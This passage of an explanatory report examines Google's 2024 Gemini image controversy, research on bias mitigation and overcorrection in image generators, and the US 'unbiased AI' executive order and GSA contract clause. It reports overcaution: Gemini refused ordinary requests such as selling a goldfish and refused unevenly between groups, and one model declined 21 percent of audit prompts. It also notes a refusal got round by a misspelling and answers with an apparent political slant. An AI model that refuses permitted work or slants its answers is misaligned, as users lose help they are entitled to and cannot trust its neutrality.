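Retrieved facts help only if the language model treats them as a reason to set the diversity instruction aside. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Wang, Phan and colleagues study the broader ability to recognise when differences between groups matter. They open with Gemini's images of Nazi soldiers and attribute such errors to a failure to distinguish fair differentiation from prejudice. Most existing tests don't discourage this failure. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that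 32 were built around treating all groups identically.

Wang and colleagues' test has 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. Half the questions call for a distinction between groups, and the rest call for equal treatment. Four of the sets are about facts, including US law. In one example, a clothing store bans headwear, and the model has to say which item the store could forbid an interviewee to wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the cap, because employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice. The other four sets are about values, such as whether to make an effort to recruit more Black management analysts. People with different politics would disagree about the right answers to those questions, and Wang and colleagues let users choose which sets to apply.

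They tested ten models with two scores. One measures how often a model makes a distinction when it should, and the other falls when the model makes one it shouldn't. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on these two scores. More capable models were better at avoiding distinctions they shouldn't make, but no better at making the ones they should.

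Telling a model to be unbiased made it miss more warranted distinctions in nearly every case, even on factual questions. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would switch to answering that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions had the opposite effect, leading models to make distinctions that weren't warranted. These tests used text questions, so they don't measure errors in images. But a language model usually does the prompt rewriting for image generators, and giving it a blanket instruction is likely to cause the same trade-off.

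Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models can recognize when a distinction is warranted but fall back on equal treatment when they must decide this and answer in one step. They had ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, first decide whether a situation called for a distinction and then answer the question. This method was the best of five at making warranted distinctions in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

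The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the score counts only the cases where a model should make a distinction, and a model that nearly always makes one will do well on it. Half the recruitment questions called for a distinction, but in the first step eight of the ten models classified more than 96 percent of all the recruitment questions that way. Zhang and colleagues also left out the factual questions, which are the closest to Gemini's errors.

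### Corrections that check the context

Peinl tested a form of context-sensitive mitigation with four language models and three open image generators. The language model identified biases a prompt might trigger and wrote up to four new prompts for the image generator. For job prompts in Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of people who weren't white rose from 25 percent to about 55 percent with three of the language models and to 48 percent with the fourth.

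Peinl also used five prompts from the Gemini controversy. The language models mostly handled "king of England" and "Viking" correctly, but Mistral's output specified three female kings out of four, as well as a person of colour. ChatGPT's output specified a female pope, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew a Black pope instead. Five prompts are too few to estimate an error rate, but the results suggest that an ordinary language model can often make the distinction that Gemini missed.

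The method was worse at following the user's prompt. When prompts were long and detailed, the language models flagged problems throughout and, for example, suggested removing the gun from an image of an armed soldier. The rewriting took about 20 seconds, compared with 14 seconds to generate four images.

Other researchers try to reduce bias without changing the wording of the prompt. *FairImagen* (2025) describes a correction tested on prompts where history determines the gender, and reports that most models still produced mostly men. That is encouraging, but the test covers only gender, and results that are "mostly" men may include errors. In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adjust a few layers inside the image generator because they found that stereotypes also form there, where rewriting the prompt can't correct them. Their method could help when an instruction does too little,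 but it doesn't determine when a correction should apply. They also focus on occupations, where showing a range of people is usually right.

Bias mitigation works much better when the system is told which stereotype a prompt evokes. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce stereotypes by rewriting prompts and by adjusting their numerical form. When they supplied the exact stereotype, a score combining bias reduction and closeness to the prompt rose by up to 9.5 points. When the system had to find the relevant stereotype in a database, the score rose by at most 2.9 points.

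A company could also let users choose how their prompts are interpreted. *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025) describes an interface that shows several interpretations of a prompt and generates an image only after the user picks one. Someone who typed "a pope" could choose between a past pope and an imagined one. The drawback is an extra step before every picture.

### Audits of current image models

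Google's recent models show little sign of the 2024 correction on open-ended prompts. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 3,200 pictures with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using prompts such as "a person" and "someone". A classifier labelled 96 percent of the people white, and it labelled nobody in Google's 1,600 pictures Black or Asian. The people were 94 percent women in Google's pictures and 71 percent men in OpenAI's.

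Krawczyk promised in 2024 that Google's results for prompts like these would keep reflecting its users around the world, and by that standard the model failed badly. But Balestri used the companies' models through cloud interfaces for developers, so the Gemini app might give different results if it rewrites prompts first.

Dai and colleagues tested two newer models, Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT Image 2. On a scale of stereotyping from 0 to 5, Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.2 and GPT Image 2 averaged 3.5. Those scores don't show how common stereotypes are in ordinary use, because the researchers selected prompts that had produced stereotypes in another model, Qwen-Image. Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21 percent of requests, mostly in the race, religion and profession categories, compared with 0.3 percent for GPT Image 2. Over-refusal is a plausible explanation, because the prompts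 did not state the stereotyped trait.

Explicit requests don't always overcome a model's default, so a model can treat requests unequally without refusing any. In scenes where Qwen-Image's default was strongest, it followed 97 percent of requests that matched the stereotype but only 54 percent of those that contradicted it. When the researchers asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man every time.

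Audits that use only English prompts for photos may understate bias. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) reports that Nano Banana 2's bias score was 27.5 percentage points higher for comics than for photos. For photos, the score was 17.4 points higher with Korean prompts than with English ones.

Overcorrection is still easy to produce. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, added diversity instructions to prompts about five occupations and generated ten pictures for each. Without the instructions, all of the chief executives from Google's Imagen 4.0 were white and half were women. With them, none were white and 90 percent were women. Grok-2, from Musk's company xAI, went from all men to all women. Neither model's results with the instructions match an equal split or the real share of chief executives who are women, which is 31 percent.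 Ten pictures is a small sample, but a generator equally likely to draw a man or a woman would produce ten women only about once in a thousand tries.

None of these prompts were historical, so the results don't show whether Google's current models would still get a 1943 German soldier wrong. They do suggest that a simple instruction overshoots because an image generator draws each picture separately. One portrait can't be diverse by itself, so the instruction may push every portrait towards a woman who isn't white. Peinl's method can avoid this because the language model plans all four prompts together.

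## The public debate and the US government's response

Experiments like these can show how a diversity instruction goes wrong, but not why Google released a faulty one. People began arguing about Google's reasons within days of the first pictures, and the US government eventually addressed the controversy in its purchasing rules.

### Politics inside Google

Elon Musk called the programming behind the pictures "anti-civilisational", according to Thao Phan's *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*. Musk also had a commercial interest, since his company xAI has positioned its chatbot, Grok, as anti-woke, according to TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government*.

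Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, at first accused Google of timidity, saying it had altered history because it was scared of bad press. He changed his mind after users turned to Gemini's written answers. Gemini would not help promote meat or sell a goldfish, and it gave no clear answer on whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality had caused more harm. Thompson concluded that a timid company would not express such opinions so openly.

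Thompson now blamed Google's culture, which he compared to Microsoft's. Microsoft employees had once celebrated finishing a phone operating system by parading with mock hearses for the iPhone and the BlackBerry. In his account, years of dominance had led Microsoft to stop questioning its goal of putting Windows everywhere. He thought Google's search monopoly had similarly let its staff believe they had a duty to tell users what to think. He wanted Google to remove employees who used the company to pursue a political programme, and the managers who had let them, up to and including Pichai.

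Douthat (2024), in *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?*, a New York Times column, also relied on Gemini's written answers. Douthat accepted that the pictures alone might have come from a misfiring setting for stock imagery. But Gemini would produce arguments for having no children and not for having a large family. It refused to give a recipe for foie gras on ethical grounds, yet treated cannibalism as morally ambiguous. Douthat argued that the importance of this slant depends on what AI becomes. Users can mock or abandon a slanted search tool, but Gemini's makers hope to build something far more powerful, in which Douthat thought a slant would be dangerous.

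In the Free Press article *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, Block and Reingold (2024) report former employees' claims that Google discouraged them from hiring white men and made engineers list the "DEI impact" (diversity, equity and inclusion) of the smallest software fixes. The most prominent of them, Shaun Maguire, worked for Google's investment arm and left in 2019, so his experience is relevant to Google's culture but hardly at all to Gemini. The investment arm called his claims baseless and inaccurate.

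Google openly said it wanted more varied people in Gemini's pictures, but none of these critics who alleged political bias produced direct evidence that anyone there wanted Gemini to falsify history or snub white users. The pictures of German soldiers are especially hard to reconcile with those motives, because someone trying to flatter minorities would be unlikely to show them in Nazi-era uniforms. A rule that varied the people shown without considering the historical period explains those pictures better.

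The uneven refusals are stronger evidence of political influence. A filter could have learned to refuse unevenly from examples, without any instruction, but people choose and label those examples, and their sense of which phrases sound racist would affect what the filter blocks. So politics could have shaped the refusals even if nobody at Google decided on them.

The written answers are the critics' best evidence, because a rule for rewriting picture prompts can't affect them. Some, such as the goldfish answer, look overcautious, while others look slanted. Block and Reingold report that Gemini answered that it was "complex" whether Hitler or Musk was more dangerous, but that the same question about Hitler and Obama was inappropriate. Still, users picked these examples for their absurdity, and a slant needn't be deliberate. Brin said Google hadn't fully understood why Gemini leaned left in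 many cases and hadn't intended it. Phan adds that Musk's chatbot turned out to be no less "woke" than its competitors, although he had launched it to be the opposite.

As people looked for someone to blame, Musk singled out a Google employee, who feared for their safety. In its public explanation, Google had not named anyone responsible for the tuning, so outsiders had little basis for blaming an individual.

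### The uses nobody listed

Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired from the ethical AI team she founded, argued in an essay for Time that Google had misapplied AI ethics by treating all uses of Gemini the same.

Mitchell recommends that teams start before launch by listing the product's foreseeable uses and misuses and charting them by whether they are likely to bring benefit or harm. The team would then work through the likely errors in each context, especially those that fall more heavily on groups subject to discrimination. The product may also need a component that works out what the user wants, for instance whether a request is historical, ambiguous or malicious.

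Mitchell thinks Google got the part about discrimination largely right. After the gorilla incident, Google could easily foresee that a bias towards white people would be a public relations disaster, so it planned for that. She guesses that the people best at foreseeing other uses had too little power.

Her method would probably have caught Gemini's inaccurate pictures of the Founding Fathers. Historical pictures are an obvious use of an image generator. In a post that Thompson reproduced, the election forecaster Nate Silver called requests such as "Vikings" "the base case, not an edge case". A team that listed historical scenes as a use would have to decide what a correct one looks like, and a few test prompts would then show that Gemini was getting them wrong.

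The German soldiers are a harder case. Gemini refused that request until the user misspelled it, so someone at Google may well have foreseen it and chosen to block it. Listing a use doesn't guarantee that the team will handle it well. The method would also have missed the uneven refusals unless the team had tried the same requests for different groups.

### Haste and brittle fixes

The argument that Google rushed the launch is based on statements from people at the company. Reviewers asked for more time before the launch, and Brin blamed insufficient testing. Mitchell's dismissal is consistent with this argument, since it followed a report in which she and her co-lead had warned about similar problems in language models. Many people saw the dismissal as a sign that Google was putting speed ahead of strategy.

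Haste helps to explain why the fault reached the public, but it doesn't explain the direction of the errors, since even a hurried team chooses what to check first.

Phan, who co-wrote the 2022 study of DALL-E 2's hidden words, places more emphasis on the technology. For prompts like "CEO" or "director", DALL-E 2 originally drew white men 97 percent of the time. Retraining a model to remove such a bias is often impractical, and collecting better data can also cause scandals. Google once tried to improve a facial recognition dataset by offering homeless people with dark skin gift cards for their biometric data. Companies therefore add a fix to a biased model instead, and Phan calls both the models and the fixes brittle.

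Phan also sees "paranoid whiteness" in the outrage, a fear of white replacement that leads people to look for confirmation even in obviously fake pictures. In Phan's view, these imagined erasures distract from the real mistreatment of minority workers at AI companies. The technical argument is sound for the historical pictures but explains less about the refusals. The argument about motives is about as hard to prove as Thompson's account of Google's staff, and it doesn't fit every critic. Robertson, for example, objected that Gemini's invented senators hid a real history of discrimination.

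### Whether accurate fakes are worth having

In the Atlantic article *The Deeper Problem With Google's Racially Diverse Nazis*, Gilliard (2024) asks whether there is a right way for Google's AI to make fake images of Nazis. Google assumed there was when it apologized for "inaccuracies".

Accuracy can make a fake historical image more harmful. A picture of an Asian woman in a German uniform would fool almost nobody, but a convincing picture of a white soldier could pass for a wartime photograph. Yet illustrators and film-makers have always invented scenes from the past, and few people think they should stop. Google's digital watermark could help people who check for it to tell a generated picture from a photograph. A company could also refuse to generate any historical scenes, but it would still have to decide what to draw for "a pope", since that prompt need not refer to a historical one.

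### Where the explanations agree

Most of these explanations can be true at once. Biased defaults created a need for correction, and adding a rule on top was the easy way to make one. Google then rushed the release without planning for historical requests. Staff politics could have influenced which mistakes the team worried about. Thompson's early charge that Google was timid is even close to Mitchell's view that the company was guarding against the scandal it could most easily foresee.

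Thompson and Mitchell disagreed much more about the remedy. Thompson wanted Google to get rid of politically motivated employees, whereas Mitchell wanted it to give ethics specialists more power.

### From Congress to an executive order

Republicans in Congress investigated whether Google had faced political pressure from outside the company. The House Judiciary Committee, chaired by Jim Jordan, began asking about Gemini in 2024 and widened its inquiry in March 2025. According to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, Jordan wrote to 16 companies, including Alphabet, Adobe and Meta, to find out whether the Biden administration had "coerced or colluded with" them to censor content. Thompson, by contrast, theorized that the pressure came from Google's own employees.

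President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. The order cites "one major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. It does not name Google or mention the German soldiers, the best-known example.

The order describes the pictures broadly correctly, but its account of their cause goes beyond the evidence. It attributes them to a model that "was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". Google had spoken of tuning, and the most likely mechanism, prompt rewriting, could have worked without any change to the image generator's training. Google also had not described its aim as a DEI requirement. Its stated reason was that it has users all over the world.

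The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- Truth-seeking. Models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty.
- Ideological neutrality. Models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

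Gemini's images of the Founding Fathers would clearly fail the first principle. Images of a varied set of teachers wouldn't, because the prompt "a teacher" has no historically correct answer. They might fail the second principle, though, since the order's definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Google could perhaps have solved that problem by publishing its diversity instruction, because the order lets vendors disclose such judgments by sharing a model's system prompt or other documents.

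The order may not apply to the kind of model that generated the images. It covers language models, which it defines by their ability to answer in natural language. That definition would include a chatbot like Gemini, but not an image generator bought on its own.

### What agencies must ask vendors

The White House budget office issued its guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the 120-day deadline. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to put the principles into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it, and it isn't binding for national security systems. For image generators, agencies must use it to decide which documents to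 request, but only "where practicable".

At a minimum, agencies must ask vendors for:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, system or data
- resources for users
- a way to report outputs that violate the principles

None of these would necessarily have exposed Gemini's faults. The optional requests are more useful because they include system prompts, the outputs that safety filters restrict, and bias test results. One suggested test uses pairs of prompts on political topics. A similar pair, such as "a white couple" and "a Chinese couple", would have revealed the uneven refusals.

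In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The Gemini case shows the weakness of self-evaluation, since Google's own testing either missed the fault or failed to stop the launch.

### The contract clause of 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), a federal purchasing agency, then tried to turn the principles into a standard contract clause. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the first two drafts. *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) invited comments on the second draft until 3 August. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that raised objections, and a major one was to the "unbiased AI principles", according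 to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

GSA gave way on much of this. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes the final text.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure the model follows the principles | Ensure the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" towards factual, objective answers |
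| Ideology | Bans manipulation for "dogma", with DEI as an example | Same ban, without naming DEI | Drops the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" |
| Government tests | Automated, unannounced | Automated, unannounced | Automated, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |

The final clause calls for contractors to prioritise "accuracy", where the order has "historical accuracy". This drops "historical", the word that best fits the Gemini pictures. The government can suspend use of a model at any time. Contractors must report within seven days any material change that makes a model's output more biased or less truthful.

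The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to add it to its main schedule of government-wide contracts on 6 November. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come. The executive order remains in force, so agencies must buy models that follow the two principles.

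### Whether a neutrality rule can be neutral

Critics object that officials who enforce neutrality must decide what counts as ideology. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but warns in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that "unsolicited ideological content" means different things to different people and could become a pretext for rejecting vendors. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers the final clause much less open to political abuse than the drafts, but thinks an administration with an agenda could still interpret "objectivity" broadly.

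The order gives some grounds for this worry, because it counts the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI, and a truthful summary of research on discrimination may need those concepts. Leaving an image model's defaults alone isn't neutral either, since a generator that draws nearly everyone white also produces racially skewed pictures, even if nobody intended it.

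The government responds that it is only choosing what to buy. The order states that although the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market, it has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. It also directs the budget office to avoid being too prescriptive and to give vendors latitude in how they comply.

That is a reasonable answer to the charge of censorship, since a company can refuse the terms and keep its other customers. It is a weaker answer to McSherry's objection, because a buyer can still favour one viewpoint. Large contracts may also affect the model that other customers get, if a company would rather maintain one version than two. A vendor whose chatbot draws a varied set of teachers also can't tell from the clause whether an agency would call that ideological.
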